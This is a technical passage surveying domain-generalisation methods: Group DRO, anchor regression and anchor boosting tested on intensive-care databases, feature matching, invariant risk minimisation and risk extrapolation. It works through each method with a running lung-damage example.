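Suppose the lung example has two training hospitals, and $N_1$ and $N_Y$ each have variance 10 at one and 20 at the other. Regression on any mixture of the two gives the scan score a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21. Group DRO chooses 20/21, the best coefficient for the noisier hospital, because the error is highest there. At a new hospital with a reversed scanner and variances of 10, this rule has a mean squared error of 75.3, compared with 10 for a rule that uses only dust exposure. Group DRO would choose the dust-only rule if one of the two training hospitals had a reversed scanner and both had variances of 10. It can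 discard an unreliable feature only if the feature's relation to the target already varies enough in training.

Noisy domains cause a further problem for Group DRO. Suppose $X$ has variance 1. At hospital A the target rises by one unit for each unit of $X$, with noise of variance 1, while at hospital B the target does not depend on $X$ and the noise has variance 10. A rule with coefficient $b$ has errors of $(1-b)^2+1$ at A and $b^2+10$ at B. The error at B is larger for every $b$ between 0 and 1, so Group DRO chooses $b=0$ and ignores hospital A. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) study minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the error at a hospital minus the lowest error achievable there. The regrets are $(1-b)^2$ at A and $b^2$ at B, and the larger of these is smallest at $b=\tfrac12$. They prove that this version also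 covers exactly the mixtures of the training domains.

Sampling noise can distort the weights in a similar way. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies Group DRO to training a language model on mathematics problems. In the worst group, the model solved 33.9% of problems at the first attempt after standard training and 37.7% after training with a simple form of Group DRO. However, the simple form concentrated its weights on about 12 groups. A version that corrects for noisy estimates spread them over about 24 groups and raised the score to 39.6%.

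### Anchor regression

Protection beyond the training mixtures requires an assumption about how the differences between domains continue. Anchor regression assumes that new domains differ in the same directions as the training domains, but possibly by more. In any domain $e$, the squared error of a linear rule $b$ has two parts,

$$R^e(b)=\mu_e(b)^2+\sigma_e^2(b),$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average residual (target minus prediction) and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the residuals around that average. If a rule predicts too little lung damage for a whole region, $\mu_e$ is positive there. Anchor regression adds an extra penalty on this first part:

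$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e R^e(b)+(\gamma-1)\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

Here $w_e$ is the share of the data from domain $e$, and the second sum is the part of the squared residuals that the domain explains. A domain whose residuals average zero adds nothing to this sum, even if its data are noisy. The domain variable is called the anchor. It can also be a number, such as the date, in which case a linear regression of the residuals on the anchor replaces the domain averages.

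With $\gamma=1$ the extra penalty disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. This regression relies on a variable, called the instrument, that affects the target only through the input and is unrelated to hidden causes.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the values in between with a model that fits the lung example. Let $X$ be dust exposure, $Y$ lung damage and $H$ unrecorded smoking. Half the patients come from a dusty region with $A=1$ and half from a clean one with $A=-1$:

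$$X\leftarrow A+H+N_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+2H+N_Y.$$

All four sources of variation are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The residual of the rule $\hat Y=bX$ is

$$(1-b)A+(3-b)H+(1-b)N_X+N_Y,$$

so its mean squared error is

$$(1-b)^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1.$$

The domain explains only the first term, which equals $(1-b)^2$ in training. Anchor regression multiplies this term by $\gamma$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(3-b)+(1+\gamma)(1-b)=0$, and therefore

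$$b=\frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2}.$$

The table shows the error in the training regions, where $A$ has mean square 1, and in regions that lie further from the average.

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient | Error, mean square 1 | Error, mean square 10 | Error, mean square 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7.67 | 14.33 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 4.42 | 4.67 | 5.08 |
| ∞ (instrumental variables) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

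With $\gamma=0$ the rule uses only comparisons between patients in the same region, which overstate the harm done by dust because of hidden smoking. With $\gamma=\infty$ it uses the comparison between regions, where average dust and average damage both differ by two units. Smoking is equally common in both regions, so this comparison gives the causal effect of 1. The rule for $\gamma=10$ has a somewhat higher error in the training regions (4.42 instead of 3.67) but a far lower one when the mean square is 25 (5.08 instead of 14.33). The causal rule beats it only when the mean square exceeds 22. Group DRO would not help here, because each coefficient gives the same error in both training regions and the method therefore returns the least-squares rule.

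Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the anchor objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. In the example, the set contains every region whose dust level differs from the average by at most $\sqrt\gamma$ units, or about 3.2 units for $\gamma=10$. With several variables, the shifts must lie in directions in which the training domains already differ, and $\gamma$ limits their squared size relative to the average squared shift in training. If the shifts affect only the inputs, the predictor approaches the causal predictor as the maximum shift size grows without limit.

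The theorem also holds when the anchor affects the target or the hidden variables directly. Suppose the regions differ in smoking instead of dust, so that $H\leftarrow A+N_H$ and $X\leftarrow H+N_X$. When $A$ has mean square 25, the causal coefficient of 1 gives an error of 105, because it does not use dust exposure as evidence about smoking. Anchor regression with $\gamma=10$ has a coefficient of 2.83 and again an error of 5.08, so the causal rule is a poor choice here even under large shifts.

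These guarantees are for linear models in which a shift adds something to a variable and leaves the coefficients unchanged, so they don't cover a reversed scanner. Anchor regression also can't exploit differences between domains that differ only in their variances. In the two-hospital example used for Group DRO, all averages are zero, so every linear rule has an average residual of zero at both hospitals, and anchor regression returns the least-squares rule for any $\gamma\ge1$.

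### Choosing the size of the shift

The right $\gamma$ depends on how far new domains lie from the old ones. If all variables, including the anchor, have a joint normal distribution, $\gamma$ can also be chosen by the share of domains whose error should stay within a given level. Anchor regression with $\gamma=3.84$ minimises that level for 95% of domains, and $\gamma=2.71$ does so for 90%. Minimising the level for 95% of domains is one of the goals Eastwood and colleagues describe.

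Real data are seldom normally distributed, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that holds out whole domains. They tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting rentals from the weather and treating each day as a domain. The 90th percentile of the days' errors was lowest when $\gamma$ was about 2, where it was 10% lower than with least squares. Values below 1 were best for the easiest days. They chose these values using the test days themselves, so the 10% figure is probably a little optimistic.

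A single $\gamma$ works badly when large shifts are rare. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two features. In nine tenths of the training data, the first feature shifts by one unit up or down, and in the remaining tenth, the second shifts by three. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so covering the rare shifts takes $\gamma=10$. The rule is then also protected against three-unit shifts in the first feature, which never occur in training, and is less accurate in the common domains.

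Londschien's alternative replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha=10\%$, it covers both kinds of shift at $\gamma=1$. In one test, models of New York taxi fares were trained on about six million trips from July 2019 and tested on trips from April 2020. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones without raising the average error much. The comparison used the April results to match settings with similar average errors, so it does not show how to choose the two values in advance. Estimates based on a few extreme domains are less precise, and ordinary anchor regression is better when the shifts follow a normal distribution.

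### A test in intensive care

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of anchor regression in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering 400,000 patients. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine level, a sign of kidney trouble, 24 hours ahead. For each of six core databases, the researchers trained on the other five and tested on the one left out. They used the remaining three databases only for testing, because the patients or recorded variables were so different: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records.

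They also developed anchor boosting. Boosting builds a predictor from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors (residuals) left by the earlier ones. In anchor boosting, the correction for a patient is the patient's own residual plus $(\gamma-1)$ times the average residual in that database. If $\gamma=4$, a patient with a residual of 0.2 in a database with an average of 0.1 counts as $0.2+3\times0.1=0.5$. The next tree therefore gives more weight to errors that a whole database shares. The linear theorem does not extend to this method, and tree models predict constant values outside the training range.

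For creatinine, Londschien and colleagues report that anchor boosting with $\gamma$ above 1 lowered the squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% on the paediatric one, with no such gain on the other four. The linear version gained between 1% and 3% on three databases, including two of the four where boosting showed no such gain, so a gain with one type of model did not reliably predict a gain with the other. Using diagnosis codes as anchors also helped predict lactate on some databases. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they violate the assumption that nothing in the model affects the anchor.

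These gains depend on a good choice of $\gamma$, which is difficult without labels from the target hospital. Londschien and colleagues left out each core database in turn and chose the value with the lowest average error on those databases. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. This standard procedure would therefore probably have missed part of the 3% gain at the children's hospital. Choosing $\gamma$ from the expected size of the shift is no easier, because the best value in the linear model fell about tenfold whenever they made the ordinary penalty on the coefficients ten times stronger.

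### What a gain of one per cent is worth

A 3% reduction in squared error shrinks the typical error by only about 1.5%, so a forecast that is usually off by 20% would be off by 19.7%. That is unlikely to change many treatment decisions, though the study did not measure effects on care. Errors also differed far more between databases than between values of $\gamma$.

Londschien and colleagues argue that the gains are still substantial. They trained models on growing numbers of patients from the target database and recorded how many were needed to match the external model. For some databases, including one from Boston where anchor boosting had gained about 1%, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model with $\gamma=1$. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the external models, so the 3% gain there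 was equivalent to adding only a few patients.

This measure is useful for planning, but it can make a small gain look large. If a 1% reduction in error is equivalent to doubling the number of local patients, then doubling them would reduce the error by only about 1%. The best argument for anchor boosting is that it needs no data beyond the database labels and takes a minute or less to train on a million observations on a 32-core machine. A hospital that has no labelled data of its own loses little by using a model trained this way, provided $\gamma$ is moderate.

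Once local data are available, the choice of $\gamma$ matters less than how one combines the two sources. Londschien and colleagues found three regimes:

- With very few local patients, it is best to use the external model unchanged.
- With more, it is best to refit the external model. For boosting, they kept the structure of each tree and moved its predictions part of the way towards values estimated from local patients. For linear models, they penalised departures from the external coefficients.
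- With many local patients, it is best to train on local data alone.

The boundaries vary by database and task. For five of the six core databases, the external data helped as much as roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would, and they added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, they helped only as much as about 100 local patients. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared a European university hospital with a Boston database, likewise found external models or data useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable. Local data are often scarce, however, and even hospitals with enough patients may hesitate to train their own model because, according to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, putting a locally trained model into use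 is slow and expensive.

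## Learning features that predict the same way in every domain

The causal methods and anchor regression work on variables that are already measured, such as dust exposure. With images, a neural network must first compute useful features $\Phi(x)$, also called the representation, from the pixels. A classifier $w$ then turns these features into a prediction. Two families of methods train $\Phi$ on several domains so that it leaves out unreliable information. Feature matching requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain, while invariant prediction requires them to have the same relation to the target.

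In the lung example, workers in one region may breathe more dust than workers in another. Dust exposure then has a different distribution in each region but predicts damage by the same rule, so invariant prediction would keep it and feature matching would not. If all the other variances are equal, the scan score has variance 21 both at a hospital with a normal scanner and at one with a reversed scanner. If the noise is also normally distributed, the score has the same distribution at both hospitals. Feature matching would then keep the score, even though a high score indicates damaged lungs at one hospital and healthy lungs at the other.

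### Matching the distribution of the features

Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues introduced, is the method mentioned earlier that learns features from which a second network cannot tell the domain. If $D$ is this second network, called the discriminator, $L_{\text{dom}}$ its loss and $\mu$ a weight, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)-\mu\,L_{\text{dom}}(D\circ\Phi).$$

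Implementations usually train all the networks at once by using a gradient-reversal layer, which flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the feature network. The discriminator is trained to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled test inputs in domain adaptation, while in domain generalisation it is trained to distinguish the training domains from one another.

CORAL (correlation alignment) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replace the discriminator with a formula. CORAL penalises the squared differences between the covariance matrices of the features in two domains, $\|C_A-C_B\|^2$. MMD first maps the features into a larger space with a function $\psi$ and then compares averages:

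$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_A[\psi(\Phi(X))]-\mathbb{E}_B[\psi(\Phi(X))]\big\|^2.$$

If $\psi$ left the features unchanged, this would compare only their means. With a suitable $\psi$, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. All three methods have class-conditional versions, which match the features separately within each class.

### Matched features with opposite labels

Matched features and a low training error do not guarantee a low test error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) with an example whose inputs are points on a line. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. A rule that gives label 1 only to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain.

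Now let $\Phi$ add 1 to the training inputs and subtract 1 from the test inputs. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the upper half has label 1 in the training domain and label 0 in the test domain, and the lower half has the reverse. Any classifier that uses these features gets each feature value wrong in exactly one of the domains, so its two error rates add to 100%. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the matching has reduced the divergence to 0 but raised the best joint error from 0 to 1.

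When label frequencies differ between domains, a classifier whose features have the same distribution in every domain must make some errors. Suppose half of the patients are ill at the training hospital and 90% at the new one. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier labels the same share of patients as ill at both. One that is perfect at the training hospital labels 50% of the new patients as ill, so it is wrong about at least 40% of them. For any classifier, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%, the difference in prevalence. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same frequencies and give 20% as the highest possible accuracy, but the correct figure is 60%.

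Zhao and colleagues extend this to features that match only partly. If $d(\cdot)$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance between two domains, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap, then

$$R^{\text{train}}+R^{\text{test}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d(Y)-d(\Phi(X))\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ more than the features do. The proof compares the true labels in training with the predicted labels there, then with the predicted labels in the test domain, and finally with the true labels in the test domain. Where predicted and true labels are compared, the distance is at most the square root of the error rate. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most $d(\Phi(X))$, because processing features cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The bound is loose. For the two hospitals with perfectly matched features it gives 7%, compared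 with the 40% found directly. Still, it applies to every algorithm that computes features in this way, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy in the test domain rose steeply for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training digits kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, though overtraining could also reduce test accuracy for other reasons.

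### When the causal feature itself shifts

Matching within each class avoids the problem with label frequencies but has another, which *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) demonstrates with a small example. In hospital terms, $x_c$ is the severity of a condition, and a patient counts as ill if $x_c\ge 0$. Each scanner adds its own offset $\alpha$, so the reading is $x_1=x_c+\alpha$. A scan of an empty bed gives only the offset, $x_2=\alpha$. All values are spread evenly over the ranges shown.

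| Hospital | Offset | Severity, ill | Severity, healthy | Reading, ill | Reading, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, the reading has the same distribution at both training hospitals, so class-conditional matching accepts it. If illness is equally common at both, ordinary matching accepts it too. A threshold of 1.5 on the reading classifies every training patient correctly, but at the new hospital it detects only a quarter of the ill patients and has an accuracy of 62.5%. The feature $x_1-x_2$, which is the severity, would give 100% accuracy at every hospital. Matching rejects this feature because severity is distributed differently at the two training hospitals.

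The offsets cancel the differences in severity exactly only by coincidence, but matching penalises the correct feature whenever patients differ in severity. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related result for discrete inputs with noisy labels. If only the input distribution changes, class-conditional matching rules out every informative invariant representation for almost all pairs of domains.

Class-conditional matching is safer when the causal feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain, but even then it can fail. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a stable feature had a complicated relation to the label and an unreliable feature had a simple one. They corrupted the unreliable feature in none of the examples in one training domain, 10% of those in the other, and all of the test examples. Test accuracy was 57.6% for ERM, 53.0% for domain-adversarial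 training, 62.9% for MMD, 63.1% for CORAL and 64.7% for the best class-conditional method. Most of these figures varied by several points between runs, so the differences between them mean little. A method that could pair examples by the true value of the stable feature reached 77.8%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that networks learn the simple feature first and then keep it, because a slight shift is enough to make it match across domains.

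### One classifier that is optimal in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to be distributed differently. It looks for features for which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best prediction is the expected value of the target. The constraint therefore means that $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in all training domains where $h$ occurs.

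This problem has two levels. Checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for each domain, and every change to $\Phi$ changes those problems. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in five steps:

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for how far $w$ is from optimal in each domain.
2. They make $w$ linear and choose a smooth penalty. The distance between $w$ and the domain's best classifier would not work. In the lung example with variances of 10, let $\Phi(x)=(X_1,\,cX_2)$ and $w=(1,0)$. The best classifier is $(1/11,\ 10/(11c))$, so the distance grows without limit as $c$ approaches the correct value of zero. Measuring how badly $w$ violates the least-squares equations instead gives $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero.
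3. They fix $w$. Otherwise the model could shrink the features and enlarge $w$ to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction.
4. They use a single feature and set $w=1$. They prove that this loses no linear invariant predictor. $\Phi$ is now the whole model.
5. They write the penalty as a derivative, so that it can be used with losses other than squared error.

The result is IRMv1, the version used in practice:

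$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The penalty is zero if, in every domain, multiplying all predictions by the same number slightly above or below 1 would not lower the error. With $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM except in how it weights the domains.

Take the two hospitals for which Group DRO and anchor regression both kept the scan score. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $s=10$ at one and $s=20$ at the other. For the rule $aX_1+bX_2$ and squared error, half the derivative is

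$$s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2.$$

This must be zero for both values of $s$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, so $b=0$, which leaves $a$ equal to 0 or 1. Only the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ and the rule that always predicts zero satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the first because its error is lower. Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_1$ here because the noise in $Y$ differs between the hospitals.

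However, the penalty can depend on small differences. The least-squares rule from the first hospital, $\tfrac1{11}X_1+\tfrac{10}{11}X_2$, is almost right at the second, where the scaling factor that minimises its error is 1.02. A small sample could produce a 2% discrepancy by chance.

### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a rule that is invariant across enough training domains is invariant across all domains. The input may be an unknown linear mixture of causes $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, as long as some linear map recovers the causes. The target is $Y=Z_1\gamma+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the causes. If the input has $d$ dimensions and $\Phi$ extracts $r$ independent combinations of them, the theorem requires more than

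$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training domains. For $d=100$, that means more than 199 domains if $r=1$, more than 100 if $r=10$ and more than 52 if $r=50$.

The domains must also be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each adds a difference the others lack. Two random halves of one data set would not qualify. Each such domain removes one way for a wrong rule to satisfy the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two or three domains were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear features.

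### Colored MNIST

Their best-known experiment uses Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test described earlier. They flip 25% of the labels at random, so a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green so that the colour agrees with the label after flipping in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

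| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone (ideal) | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone (ideal) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM relies mainly on colour. Its training accuracy is above 85%, probably because it has also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRMv1's accuracy is 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test domain, where it is within about six points of a model given images without colour.

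The comparison gave IRMv1 an advantage over ERM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings to maximise its lowest accuracy across all three domains, including the test domain, but did not tune ERM this way. Choosing by training accuracy would not have worked, because models that use colour score higher in training than models that use shape. The result shows that IRMv1 can find the stable feature, but not that a user could choose the right settings without test data.

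### Unreliable features with a stable combination

A combination of features can have a stable relation to the label even when no single feature in it does. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this to show how IRM fails with too few domains. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. Invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every domain, while the other $d_e$ features, called environmental, have a distribution within each class that changes between domains. The researchers assume unlimited data from each training domain, so their results do not depend on sampling error.

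If the features mix linearly, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training domains, except in degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and their class averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects the wrong predictor.

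Suppose scans contain two marks that have nothing to do with the disease, each with variance 1. At the first hospital, the marks average 3 and 1 for ill patients and −3 and −1 for healthy ones. At the second, they average 1 and 3 for ill patients and −1 and −3 for healthy ones. Each mark's relation to illness differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the marks averages 4 for ill patients and −4 for healthy ones at both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same at both hospitals.

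Now add a genuine sign of disease that averages 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, also with variance 1. If the classes are equally common, this sign alone gives 84% accuracy at every hospital. Combining it with the sum of the marks gives 99.9% at both training hospitals, but about 1% at a third hospital where the marks have the opposite relation to illness. The sum alone would be more accurate than the genuine sign in training. This illustrates another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues, that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the best invariant one.

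A third training hospital would reveal the problem if the marks there averaged 2 and 1 for ill patients, because their sum would average 3 instead of 4. But images may contain thousands of environmental features, and few data sets have thousands of domains.

With nonlinear features, collecting more domains may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all features for inputs elsewhere. On the training domains it is almost indistinguishable from the correct solution. It differs on a share of training inputs of at most

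$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the region that counts as close. For $d_e=1000$ and $\epsilon=1.5$, that is about three inputs in a hundred trillion. The IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, nearly every input falls outside the region, and the model behaves like ERM. If the environmental features are strong enough and reverse their relation to the label, it misclassifies more than 97% of inputs, less a small correction.

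As with "cat XOR pixel", the objective allows such a model, but the theorem does not show that ordinary training would find it. IRMv1 found a useful solution on Colored MNIST, where the test images use the same shapes and colours as the training images.

### Predictors that pass the IRMv1 test without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that remains even with unlimited data and any number of domains. They reduced Colored MNIST to a label, a shape and a colour, each coded as +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. In the table, a positive output favours the label that the shape indicates, and the loss is half the squared error.

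| Rule | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule IRMv1 learns relies on colour even more than ERM's does, yet its penalty is zero. In the test domain, the correct output is 0 when colour agrees with shape and 0.98 when it disagrees, but the rule outputs 0.96 and 0.29 respectively. One output is too high and the other too low, and the errors balance so that multiplying both outputs by the same factor would not reduce the loss. The original two-level problem would exclude this rule because an unrestricted classifier could correct the two outputs separately, whereas IRMv1 limits $w$ to a single multiplier.

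Adding more domains of this type does not exclude the rule, because the condition for a zero penalty is linear in the reliability of the colour. A rule that satisfies the condition for two values of that reliability satisfies it for all values. Extra domains help only if they change which of the permitted rules has the lowest average loss.

The practical damage may be smaller than it looks from the table. All the rules except the last follow the shape, so they are right 90% of the time in every domain, and only their confidence is wrong. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding coloured digits, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM instead of a higher one. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM.

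Sampling noise causes a different problem. IRM finds the invariant rule when shape agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time and colour disagrees with it exactly 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three training domains. But when Kamath and colleagues changed these probabilities by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, only the rule that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint exactly. A large $\lambda$ can therefore destroy a useful model. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a possible example, in which IRMv1, with one way of optimising the penalty, had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing on two versions of Colored MNIST. A model that gives each label a probability of 50% has the same loss.

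Even the exact form of IRM can select a poor predictor when there are several invariant ones. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two. One has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the other's loss varies between domains. If the second does slightly better in the training domains, IRM selects it, even though its loss approaches 0.50 elsewhere, which is no better than always predicting zero.

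Whether an invariance found in training extends to new domains depends on how the domains are related. Suppose they form a family controlled by a parameter, such as how reliably colour predicts the label. If the probabilities are only known to change continuously with the parameter, the invariance could fail just outside the training range. If they follow an analytic function, one whose behaviour on any interval determines it everywhere, then for discrete data almost any two training domains are enough for exact IRM to find an invariance that holds across the family.

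### Making the errors equal

Risk extrapolation (REx) drops the search for a common classifier and compares the errors in the training domains. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from Group DRO and its mixtures of the $m$ training domains. They allow the mixture weights to be negative, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$, as long as they still add up to 1:

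$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR^e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR^e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR^e.$$

On Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour alone has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains, and a rule based on shape alone has 25% in both. Group DRO, which corresponds to $\lambda_{\min}=0$, prefers the colour rule because its worst-case error is lower, at 20%. With $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the colour rule's extrapolated error is $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$, exactly its error in the test domain. The shape rule's error stays at 25%, and the shape rule is preferred when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. Extrapolation works well here because the test domain lies on the line through the two training domains. In other problems, the negative weights may correspond to negative probabilities, which no real domain has.

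Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more effective. It adds a penalty on the variance of the errors:

$$\sum_eR^e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R^1,\dots,R^m).$$

In a linear model with constant noise and all causes recorded, a rule is provably the causal one if its error is the same under three different interventions on each input. Each intervention fixes that input at a set value.

With the settings from the IRM paper, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for Group DRO. These settings again depended on the test domain. With settings chosen using only the training domains, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on a benchmark version of the task. V-REx outperformed IRM more clearly when the training domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. Under pure covariate shift, IRM helps little because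 the relation between the full input and the label is already invariant, but V-REx can still improve performance on the domains where the model does worst.

REx fails when some domains are noisier than others, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. At the two lung hospitals, where the variances are 10 and 20, the correct rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20, and REx penalises it for the difference. The only linear rule with equal errors is $\hat Y=X_2$, which uses the scan score and has an error of 1 at both hospitals. Its error would be 81 at a hospital with a reversed scanner and variances of 10. IRM chooses correctly between these two rules because a change in noise does not affect the best prediction from $X_1$.

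*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proposes a further variant that keeps the model's average output for each label the same across domains. This rules out the false solution found by Kamath and colleagues, because that solution's average output for the positive label falls from 0.70 to 0.67 as the reliability of the colour falls from 80% to 75%. On one version of Colored MNIST, the variant had a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 with the same optimisation method and 0.24 for a reference model. But the variant shares a weakness with class-conditional matching and would accept the misleading scanner reading in the example by Mahajan and colleagues.

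### Keeping enough information when domains are few

Another repair adds an information bottleneck to IRM. Among the representations that satisfy the invariance condition, it favours the one that retains the least information about the input, measured by the mutual information $I(\Phi(X);X)$. This is meant to remove environmental features that the prediction does not need. The remaining features should be stable if the training domains are varied. When there are few domains, though, a background colour may predict the label as well as the shape does, and compression may keep the colour because it is simpler.

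Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, describe this risk in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. They identify two conditions that any successful model must meet:

- It must be optimal in every training domain.
- Its features must retain all the information that the input contains about the causal features.

These conditions do not guarantee success. When the training domains together cover every value of the causal features, a model that is optimal in all of them will also work elsewhere if one of three further conditions holds: its features depend only on the causal ones, the training domains cover every combination of causal and environmental features, or the model remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves the causal features unchanged. Nobody can verify these three conditions from a few domains. Even choosing the transformations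 requires knowledge of the task, since changing the colours in a picture is harmless for most objects but not for a traffic light.

Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods pursue a sufficient condition in a way that violates a necessary one. Zhao and colleagues showed that matching features violates the first necessary condition when label frequencies differ between domains. A strong bottleneck can violate the second. In a test with four styles of picture, raising the bottleneck's weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy on unseen sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%, but hardly changed it on unseen photographs (97.7% and 97.5%). Photographs, paintings and cartoons contain colours and textures that sketches lack, so a model that keeps only the simplest sufficient features may discard the outlines it needs to classify sketches.

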